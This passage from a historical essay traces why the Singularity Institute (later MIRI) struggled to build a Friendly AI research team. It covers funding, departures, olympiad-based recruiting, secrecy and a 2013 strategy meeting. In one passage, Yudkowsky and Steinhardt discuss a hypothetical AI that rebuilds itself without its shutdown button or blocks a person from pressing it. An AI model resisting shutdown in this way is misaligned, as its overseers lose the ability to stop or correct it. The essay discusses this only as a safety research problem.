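Other staff did many kinds of work. Vassar was planning a Persistent Problems Group, in which recognised experts would make sense of the research on popular but confusing subjects such as nutrition. The group was meant to show that there is a general skill of understanding the world, and the institute told Karnofsky that it might end up outside the organisation. Muehlhauser spent more than a hundred hours of his internship writing the institute's first strategic plan. He later tried to write papers when he wasn't helping with the Summit or running the institute.

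He estimated that 30 to 40 papers were "just waiting to be written", with the ideas already worked out in people's heads, emails and blog posts. That is probably optimistic, since writing an argument down often shows that it is incomplete, but it suggests that by 2011 the institute had work ready for competent researchers who did not meet the standard for the Friendly AI team.

From 2008 to 2010 the Singularity Institute listed 15 papers, while Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute reported 22 journal articles and 34 book chapters. The Oxford group had about $711,000 in the year to October 2009, not vastly more than the Singularity Institute received that year, and Sotala thought the two had roughly similar numbers of full-time staff. However, much of the Oxford work had nothing to do with AI, and Sotala conceded that Yudkowsky's essays might prove more influential than all the papers combined.

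### Whether more money would have helped

In February 2011 Karnofsky asked whether substantially more funding would lead to substantially more work. The institute answered that it had no immediate plans for the extra money, but wanted a small surplus in case it met "great people" to hire. It expected a project to build Friendly AI to cost several million dollars a year once it had the right theory and team. By its own account, the institute in early 2011 was short of people it wanted to hire more than of money to hire them.

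Karnofsky saw little evidence that the institute had the right people. He accepted many of its controversial premises, but he expected a team with rare insight to have produced something impressive along the way, such as patents, publications or a better speech recognition program. The institute replied that it had often changed direction, as when Yudkowsky gave up on Flare, and that publishing useful advances in AI might help someone else build a dangerous AI.

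That May Karnofsky put similar questions to Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had become a donor. In the exchange, which they edited together (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011), Tallinn said he had limited knowledge of the institute's research output and that its main contribution was pointing out the problem. He wanted it to develop tools for making AGI safer, such as a hidden "tripwire" that would shut an AI down if its behaviour departed from what its designers expected. He thought the institute had enough money for its current work, and that the obvious use for more was to expand the search for answers.

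Karnofsky compared building such tools in 2011 to designing Facebook before the internet. Tallinn answered that he put the chance of dying in an AGI disaster above 10%, and that someone with a terminal illness doesn't wait for the ideal moment to look for a cure. Dario Amodei, later chief executive of Anthropic, was also on the call and doubted that "friendly" and "unfriendly" AI were definite enough concepts to apply to whatever happened.

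Tallinn had a stake as a donor, but he was also a lifelong programmer, and he vouched for the staff as very intelligent and immersed in the problem. His endorsement is some evidence of their ability, but weaker evidence of their results. Amodei's doubt is more relevant to hiring. If the central ideas were still too vague to work with, a larger payroll would have paid for more people who first had to decide what their job was.

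Ten months after the GiveWell conversation, Muehlhauser described the institute as short of both researchers and funding. Asked what it would do with $100 million, he said he would probably make the case for its mission to each of the world's top mathematicians, AI researchers, physicists and philosophers, and offer the ones he persuaded enough money to come. The institute's needs may not have changed much since February, but Muehlhauser, its new director, had more ambitious plans for spending money and wanted to hire before the theory was ready.

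### Who left, and why

Muehlhauser also said in that interview that the research team "took a hit", referring to his own promotion. He had arrived as an intern in April 2011, joined the staff as a researcher at the end of the summer, and became executive director in November. Shulman had joined as a researcher at the same time as Muehlhauser, so unless someone else left unannounced, the institute ended the year with one more salaried researcher than it had in the spring.

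Two other people left or prepared to leave, but neither had been working on Friendly AI theory. Murray, who had run the fellows program, resigned at the end of the summer to pursue a business opportunity connected with his interest in making people more effective. Vassar was starting a personalised medicine company, later called MetaMed. He gave up his salary at his own suggestion, kept the title of president for the time being, and left in 2012. These explanations come from Muehlhauser, who was trying to reassure supporters about the turnover and would probably not have mentioned a quarrel. Both are plausible, though, and Vassar went on to run the company.

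No reason is recorded for Emerson's departure in 2009. Michael Wilson, one of the institute's only two researchers in 2005, was not among the staff it described to GiveWell in 2011, and there is no account of when or why he stopped working there. Herreshoff never seems to have held a permanent full-time post.

There is no record of anyone quitting over pay, but the institute's low salaries may have discouraged people from applying, which a list of departures would not show. There is also no record of a researcher resigning over a disagreement about Friendly AI. The clearest disagreement was with Goertzel, who stayed for about three years.

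In late 2011 a questioner in the Less Wrong thread about the institute's lack of rigor said that Yudkowsky's years of blogging had apparently not produced even one full-time Friendly AI researcher for the institute. Shulman did not dispute this. He said that more and more talented mathematicians and computer scientists were taking an interest, some of them by starting doctorates in AI, but that there had not been "much of a core FAI team and research program" for them to join. He was fairly confident that, with abundant funding, the institute could build a competent team over time from people he already knew.

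## Why so few suitable people were found

In *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor*, Shulman said that the people he had in mind would include some with doctorates from the best AI and computer science programs, or with contest results that one person in 100,000 could match. He was less sure that the institute could gather enough world-class talent to make up a large share of everyone working on AGI. He pointed out that the Manhattan Project had 21 scientists who had won or would later win Nobel Prizes.

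Luke Muehlhauser was more pessimistic, writing in June 2012 that the number of people on Earth who qualified for the Friendly AI team might be "very close to 0".

### A tiny pool

Muehlhauser listed six main criteria in *Building toward a Friendly AI team*:

- high intelligence and mathematical skill, probably at the level of an IMO medallist, because the team would have to create a lot of new mathematics
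- trustworthiness, because most of the work would be on AI designs that could be dangerous in less careful hands
- robust altruism, because the fate of humanity might depend on the team
- determination and hard work
- deep commitment to reducing AI risk, so that Google or a hedge fund could not hire people away with dangerous knowledge in their heads
- unusual rationality, partly to avoid philosophical confusion and partly to help the group hold together

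He singled out commitment to AI risk as a reason the number was so low. After a reader told him that his estimate sounded "terribly arrogant" until one noticed that requirement, he edited the post to emphasise it. Few mathematicians were thinking about AI risk in 2012, so the requirement excluded nearly all of them, however gifted.

Muehlhauser therefore proposed to train people who did not yet qualify. He thought mathematical ability was harder to change than the other criteria, so the institute would start by finding people who had it. It would train them in rationality and AI risk, concentrate on the few who became deeply committed to both, and select the most altruistic, trustworthy, hard-working and determined. It would then try them out for three months and keep the best. If this could work, the number of people who could eventually meet all six criteria mattered more than the number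 who already did.

Such requirements quickly shrink a large group, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose there are 6,000 olympiad medallists. If 5% of them care about AI risk, 300 are left. If 10% of those have a suitable character, 30 are left, and if 10% of those are available, the institute has 3 candidates. If the mathematical requirement were loosened so that 60,000 people met it, the same percentages would leave 30.

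Anyone actually making this estimate would have to guess the percentages, probably by using rates for people in general and assuming that the filters are independent, so that passing one doesn't change the odds of passing another. But somebody who cares about AI risk is probably more willing than most to change jobs because of it. If half of the suitable people were available instead of a tenth, there would be 15 candidates instead of 3. Passing one filter can also make passing another less likely. Wei Dai, commenting on Muehlhauser's post, argued that a highly rational person would be uncertain about morality, so might not come across as altruistic, and would be ready to drop AI risk if better evidence came along. If so, the most rational candidates would tend to fail the tests of altruism and commitment. Using the looser bar also means tacitly assuming that the extra 54,000 mathematicians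 could do the work.

A young mathematician in the same discussion thought that many of them could. The commenter wrote that a new theory needs a few people with lots of creative ideas and many more who can understand and develop those ideas, and that plenty of mathematicians are content to belong to the larger group. The institute could save a lot of money by accepting more average mathematicians who met the other criteria, but only if it had someone to supply the ideas and was willing to share them.

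The institute had also done little to find out how large the pool was. One forum reader had won an IMO gold medal twenty years earlier, one of only four their country had ever won, and said that no one looking for mathematical talent had ever called or emailed them. A recent silver medallist had much the same experience. Programmers were in greater demand, and an IOI silver medallist said that finance firms and start-ups had approached them steadily throughout four years of university. These accounts come from three people on one forum, but they suggest that the institute would have had little competition for some of the mathematicians it wanted.

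In December 2009 a reader told Yudkowsky that countries' olympiad training camps would probably be happy to host a guest lecture, and that the students would grasp the whole problem from a half-hour talk. Somebody from the institute replied that the institute knew alumni of the American mathematics and computing camps. In June 2012 *Reaching young math/compsci talent* still listed attending the IMO among the things the institute could do with more money. By then the institute was also preparing SPARC, a summer rationality program for high-school students with exceptional mathematical ability, at a cost of about $30,000. It planned to have the opening chapters of Yudkowsky's Harry Potter novel printed cheaply in Taiwan for leading mathematics departments, and to send bright students copies of *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a collection of academic essays.

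Most of the people the institute had met before then had come to it through its own mailing list, forum and events. Few of them were suitable, but that is only weak evidence about how many other mathematicians the institute could have persuaded.

The preference for young people narrowed the search further. One reader asked whether the institute would turn away Edward Witten, a celebrated mathematical physicist then aged 60, and Muehlhauser answered that it was targeting young people but was open to older ones. Another reader summarised a 1988 review by the psychologist Dean Simonton, which found that mathematicians' output peaks in their late twenties or early thirties and later drops below a quarter of that peak, but that the average quality of their contributions does not change with age. The same reader then recalled citing newer studies that found middle-aged scientists the most productive.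 On that evidence, the institute had better reason to expect young people to be persuadable than to be better at mathematics.

### Discouragement by the requirements page

In 2009, Kaj Sotala and Nick Tarleton were among the readers who said the requirements page was discouraging. Yudkowsky replied that it applied only to people who wanted to join the final programming team.

His answer was accurate, but it reached only people who were still following the institute. The page did not drive Sotala or Tarleton away for good, since both were involved with the institute around that time. People who had given up on the institute years earlier were probably not reading its calls for visitors, so the discussion cannot show how many people it lost.

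In *Yudkowsky and MIRI*, Kaufman recalled that the page also put off a machine learning researcher, who told him in 2017 that a crank had clearly written it. Kaufman had at first taken it for a parody. The researcher's low opinion of Yudkowsky extended to everything connected with him, including effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The researcher reacted just as badly to *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, so taking down the page would probably not have won this person over. Still, the researcher had the technical judgement the institute was looking for, and saw the page as a reason to stop listening.

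Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science at Stanford, thought the problem went beyond any one document. In a January 2014 conversation that MIRI (2014) summarised and paraphrased, he told Muehlhauser that cultural distance and poor communication might be deterring researchers more than the unfamiliar steps in the argument. He would have begun with the harm that badly engineered software already does, then pointed out that people increasingly rely on autonomous systems. Muehlhauser had once drafted a paper along these lines, "Trustworthy autonomous programs", but said that some people were not excited by that framing.

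The requirements page cannot account for most of the shortage, because no Friendly AI team formed even after the institute switched from discouraging applicants to encouraging them. Salamon urged hesitant people to apply, and many did.

### Whether olympiads test the right skill

When Yudkowsky stated his preference for olympiad competitors in 2009, a doctoral student who had met many superstars at the IOI objected that skill at small problems does not necessarily carry over to research. The student said that an AI researcher has to build up a body of work, see analogies between theories and predict which direction will be most fruitful. The student had also met people at Google who were as brilliant as the IOI superstars.

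The argument resumed in 2012, when a reader asked, "What is with you guys and the math olympiad?" This reader had won a medal in another international science olympiad after putting off the first round until the last moment, and had not found the questions hard. Two former teammates were by then studying medicine "to make money". The story is a good reason not to treat medals as a sign of character, but Muehlhauser had listed character separately and wanted the contests only as evidence of mathematical ability.

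He asked his critics for a stronger predictor of raw ability than the IMO, the Putnam (a very hard contest for North American undergraduates) or a perfect score on the mathematics SAT at an early age. Someone suggested original research. Another reader replied that few young people have done any, and had heard from members of graduate admissions committees that most research by students at that stage is bad. When it is good, the adviser may deserve much of the credit for choosing the problem and guiding the student.

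Paul Christiano, a research associate of the institute who had won an IMO silver medal, gave the most careful defence of using contest results. He wrote that contests miss most people as intelligent as the medallists, but produce far fewer false positives than almost any other sign available before a research career begins. He thought some medallists were below the usual medal-winning level, and called himself a very marginal medallist.

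A test of that kind is very useful to a university with too many good applicants, because it can miss most of them and still fill its places. The institute had too few, and a strong mathematician it overlooked might have been one of only three. Muehlhauser partly allowed for this by asking for people at "the IMO medal-winning level", with or without a medal. But another reader pointed out that asking people to write in if they had done well on the Putnam would lose those who thought their score was luck. This reader wanted the institute to collect the names of everyone interested and judge their ability itself.

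Other critics worried that a person whose best achievement was a contest result would still need five or ten years of study before doing basic research. Somebody replied that the institute could use those years to interest the student in rationality and in threats to human survival. That was sensible if the theory could wait until the 2020s, but the institute also argued that it had to finish before somebody built a dangerous AI.

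One commenter thought that recruiting mathematicians would reduce the chances of success, because inventors had usually not been mathematicians. The Wright brothers needed little mathematics, and their most powerful tool was a wind tunnel. Another reader offered Alan Turing and John von Neumann as counterexamples. The commenter answered that the engineers Tommy Flowers and Konrad Zuse had built the early machines without guidance from Turing's theory. A third reader pointed to public-key cryptography, which lets strangers exchange secret messages and came out of pure mathematics. The historical examples suggest that inventors are better suited to building machines, but the Wrights could test a wing, watch it fail and try again, which the institute did not believe anyone could safely do with a seed AI.

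Wei Dai's objection was more damaging. The plan seemed to be for one philosophical thinker, Yudkowsky, to work with a group of mathematicians, and Wei Dai asked how the others would catch his mistakes. He thought the institute should not build a team at all if it could not find a second philosophical thinker who was good enough. He also wanted recruits who strongly suspected a flaw in every idea. A mathematics contest does not test for this, because the organisers have already made sure that each problem makes sense and has an answer.

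Olympiads were therefore a reasonable way to find people who could learn to prove difficult theorems, but they did little to identify who could decide which theorems an AI's safety depended on. In 2013, Steinhardt was still telling Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser that mathematicians might not have the best skills for the job.

### Little for outsiders to read or join

The Less Wrong exchange in which Shulman described his possible recruits began with a questioner's claim that "essentially no academics" believed the institute was doing high-quality research. Shulman named some exceptions, including the philosopher David Chalmers, who had called its work on decision theory a major advance but was frustrated that the institute had not done more to explain it to academic specialists. Shulman admitted that the institute was poorly integrated with universities and had no staff with doctorates. Yudkowsky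 was also reluctant to release anything he thought relevant to building AGI. Shulman thought the big issues were "problems in recruiting and the policies of secrecy". The two were connected, because outsiders could not judge or improve work that the institute kept to itself.

Wei Dai pressed the institute to publish more of its strategic thinking. Open discussions of decision theory on Less Wrong had produced significant progress and created a group of people strongly interested in the subject, some of whom became the institute's research associates. He thought the same could happen with strategy, and that publication would also let outsiders find mistakes and help donors see that the institute had good reasons for its decisions.

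Muehlhauser said he expected to learn more from talking for an hour each with Christiano and the philosopher Nick Bostrom than from four hours of writing up his views for casual readers. He also feared that readers without enough background would decide he was crazy. He thought decision theory had attracted people because most of them could agree on when somebody had produced a result, whereas nobody might ever know whether a strategy had been right. This answers the proposal about strategy, but it also strengthens the case for publishing technical work.

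Yudkowsky had put off publishing some of that work himself. When readers asked him to post timeless decision theory, his account of how an agent should choose when other agents can predict its reasoning, he said it would take a long sequence of posts to write up. Wei Dai suspected that he was overestimating the difficulty. Yudkowsky put his book on rationality first because he thought nobody was teaching the basics it would cover and he hoped it would help him recruit a team.

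Yudkowsky later explained that readers had found drafts of the book unexciting. He suspected that the drafts lacked energy because he had put it into the Harry Potter novel he was writing in his time off. The novel and the Center for Applied Rationality had already achieved much of what he wanted from the book, which made finishing it less worthwhile. He may have been right about how to reach a wide audience, but the novel and the training centre did not give mathematicians theorems to work on.

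He also had a serious reason for secrecy. In 2013 he estimated that only 10% of the work on Friendly AI would go into getting the AI's goals right, and 90% into building the rest of the AI so rigorously that those goals kept working as it improved itself. If so, most publications on how to build a safe AI would also help people build an unsafe one.

Readers doubted that this could work for a team. One argued that if the project's safety depended on half a dozen people keeping secrets perfectly, the institute was failing by its own standards. Another thought it might be good for a former team member to go to Google, because they could warn the institute about dangerous work there. A third imagined a potential donor backing away after learning that the institute was training high-school students because it couldn't find researchers it trusted, that the leader had written a popular Harry Potter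 story, and that all the results were secret.

As a compromise, one reader suggested separating out limited mathematical problems and offering grants for them, which would have opened the work to people with no training in AI or rationality. Another suggested publishing safe problems and inviting whoever solved them best to work on the dangerous ones, which would have tested candidates on something much closer to the job than an olympiad. For either proposal, the institute first needed problems it could state clearly enough to give to other people.

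### No theory to implement

A programmer who had joined in 2004 could not have started on the AI, because the institute required the theory to come first. The missing theory fully explains the lack of programming work, but it cannot by itself explain the lack of mathematicians, who might have wanted to work on an unfinished theory.

The institute had not set out the unsolved problems for potential recruits. In June 2012 Muehlhauser listed a document called *Open Problems in Friendly AI* among the things it could write with more money. He hoped that even people who doubted AI risk would find the problems interesting. On 27 October 2013, about ten years after the search began, Yudkowsky said that one of his next tasks was to describe such problems as quickly as possible, perhaps with a first draft on Facebook.

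He said this at a five-person meeting about the organisation's strategy. The others were Muehlhauser, Steinhardt, Holden Karnofsky of GiveWell, and Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. The institute, now called MIRI, published an edited transcript. It was holding research workshops at the time. Christiano was writing up a theory from the November 2012 workshop and had given a talk on it at Harvard. Benja Fallenstein had been working on the theory for many weeks, and Yudkowsky thought Fallenstein might be acquiring the skills he was looking for.

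MIRI had found a problem that outsiders could work on, which it called the Löbian obstacle. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in mathematical logic, applies to formal systems strong enough for arithmetic. If such a system can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, then it is true", it can also prove the statement itself. A consistent system of this kind therefore cannot prove, for every statement, that its own proofs are reliable.

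This is a problem for an AI that acts only when it has proved an action safe. To approve a better AI with the same rule and the same logic as its replacement, it would have to trust whatever the replacement will prove, and the theorem rules out that kind of general trust. It could approve an AI with a weaker logic, but that AI would have to give its own successor an even weaker one.

Yudkowsky told the meeting that people kept misunderstanding why he cared about the obstacle. He valued it because it was "crisp and mathy", so other people could begin to work on how an AI reasons about itself. He did not think it was especially important, and he thought the right theory of AI might never run into it. He guessed that stating the problem had been about half the work. He and Herreshoff had also tried to solve it, to make sure it was not easy.

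Amodei thought this was unnecessary because researchers were clever enough to do the rest if Yudkowsky wrote down in ordinary English what the problem was and why it mattered. According to the summary of disagreements published with the transcript (MIRI, 2014), Yudkowsky replied that he would treasure such people but did not intend to rely on them, and that MIRI had to solve 50% or 80% of a problem before anyone else could take it on.

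Discussing a real example with Steinhardt, Yudkowsky asked for a design for an AI that can rewrite itself but has no reason to remove its own shutdown button. Steinhardt suggested treating the AI as a program that reads a 0 or a 1 every thousand instructions and has to stop when it reads a 1. Yudkowsky objected that this described the machine and ignored the intelligence running on it. He said an AI that wanted to build the highest possible stack of red blocks would construct a new machine without the button, because the stack would be lower if someone switched the AI off.

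Steinhardt then proposed an AI that pursued its goal as well as it could while always keeping the button. Yudkowsky pointed out that the AI would still put a hand in the way when it saw a person reaching for the button, and Steinhardt agreed. He concluded that the hard version of the problem depended on other problems, including how to describe an AI that is part of the world it reasons about. He didn't think the hard version was the right problem to work on yet.

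Both men could find support for their views in this exchange. Steinhardt's early answers missed what Yudkowsky was asking, which suggests that an informal description is not enough. But in one conversation, with no preparation, Steinhardt came to understand the difficulty and identified something that had to come first, which is a good start for a new colleague.

If Yudkowsky was right about how much he had to do before others could help, the institute needed him to spend much more time on the theory during the years when he was writing essays and books. If Amodei was right, the institute could have published rough descriptions in 2004 and seen who responded. Either way, it spent years looking for mathematicians before it had a list of problems for them. I think this is a stronger explanation than the shortage of talent, because Christiano and Fallenstein were making progress within a year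 of the 2012 workshop.

### Whether the team should have been small

Ben Goertzel, the institute's former director of research, rejected the reasoning behind a closed theoretical project. In a 2010 blog post, he criticized what he called the institute's "Scary Idea", that building advanced AGI without first proving it safe would very probably end the human race. He had seen no rigorous argument for it. He expected people to learn how to make AGI ethical by building early systems, such as artificial toddlers and game characters, and studying how they behaved. Goertzel had his own AGI project to defend, but if he was right, the work needed experimenters and engineers more than a few exceptional mathematicians, and it could have started at once.

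Karnofsky reached a similar conclusion about the team, though he did not think the problem was any easier. At the 2013 meeting he said it was too hard for Yudkowsky and a "self-crafted team". He thought it needed a large, varied community of brilliant academics, like the one that works on string theory, and better AI tools than anyone then had. Muehlhauser called it "quite a reasonable objection" to ask how a team at a nonprofit could build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI.

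Yudkowsky answered that he didn't think in those terms, but saw a problem and tried to gather resources to attack it. He would have been more enthusiastic about a public field if he could see how everybody could learn to build a Friendly AI without somebody having learned to build an ordinary AGI five years earlier. Karnofsky replied that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back, often with the government taking control. Yudkowsky also said that MIRI did not have to run the project, as long as whoever did was far more concerned about safety than any existing AI project.

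Karnofsky and Yudkowsky disagreed about why academics were not already working on Friendly AI. Karnofsky thought they lacked cause neutrality, the willingness to choose a problem for its importance instead of inheriting it from a field. He expected good researchers' other shortcomings to disappear once they took up Friendly AI for any reason. Yudkowsky believed academics lacked several other things too. For instance, people who proposed ways to make AI safe rarely attacked their own ideas as a computer security expert would.

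Steinhardt said his adviser scolded him for that failing, so at least one academic had the skill. Amodei thought the argument was circular, because all of Yudkowsky's examples came from Friendly AI, a subject hardly anyone had studied seriously. Steinhardt added that Yudkowsky seemed to rate people by how much they agreed with things he found obvious. He advised MIRI not to judge newcomers by their specific proposals until they had spent at least 100 hours on the subject. If Steinhardt was right, some of the shortage came from testing people on a skill they had not had time to learn.

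Wei Dai worried that a small team might succeed by its own standards and still be wrong. Shulman had told him that such a team could abandon any design it could not show to be safe. Wei Dai replied that security proofs in cryptography often turn out to be wrong, or to rely on a definition of security that left something out, even after decades of work by a whole field. He expected Friendliness to be harder, because it was harder to define and researchers could not test it as easily. A few people working in secret would also have had far fewer critics than the cryptographers.

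Later events went against the institute's belief that building AGI depended on an insight that a few people might have. In 2013 Yudkowsky remarked that neural networks, programs that learn from large numbers of examples, had "lost", and Steinhardt told him that they were the hottest thing in the field. In 2026 the most capable AI systems are neural networks made by large companies, chiefly Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These companies employ thousands of people, train their models in enormous data centres, and use AI to write much of their code. AI might still begin to improve itself as quickly as the institute's founders expected, but this would probably involve far more people and computers than they had imagined.

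Safety research has also grown well beyond a single team. Researchers at large companies, universities, nonprofits and government institutes now study how to align AI and how to understand what goes on inside it. In 2013 Steinhardt predicted that as people gave AI more complicated goals, they would work on ways for it to learn those goals without someone writing them out by hand. Yudkowsky asked who was working on the general problem and said he believed the answer would still be nobody in thirty years. Within about ten years, companies were routinely training models on people's judgements of the models' answers. This only partly refutes Yudkowsky, because he had in mind a much harder problem that would remain after an AI became far more intelligent than its makers.

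The size of these laboratories shows that they can build very capable AI, but not that they can make a superhuman one safe. Their methods for aligning and monitoring today's models are still imperfect. The institute may therefore have been wrong about who would build AGI but right that the builders would not have solved the safety problem first.

MIRI has since turned to policy work. *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* (2024) listed international cooperation to halt AI progress among MIRI's priorities, a goal that requires persuading governments and the public. One reader asked how confident MIRI was that an organisation built for foundational research could make a difference in policy.
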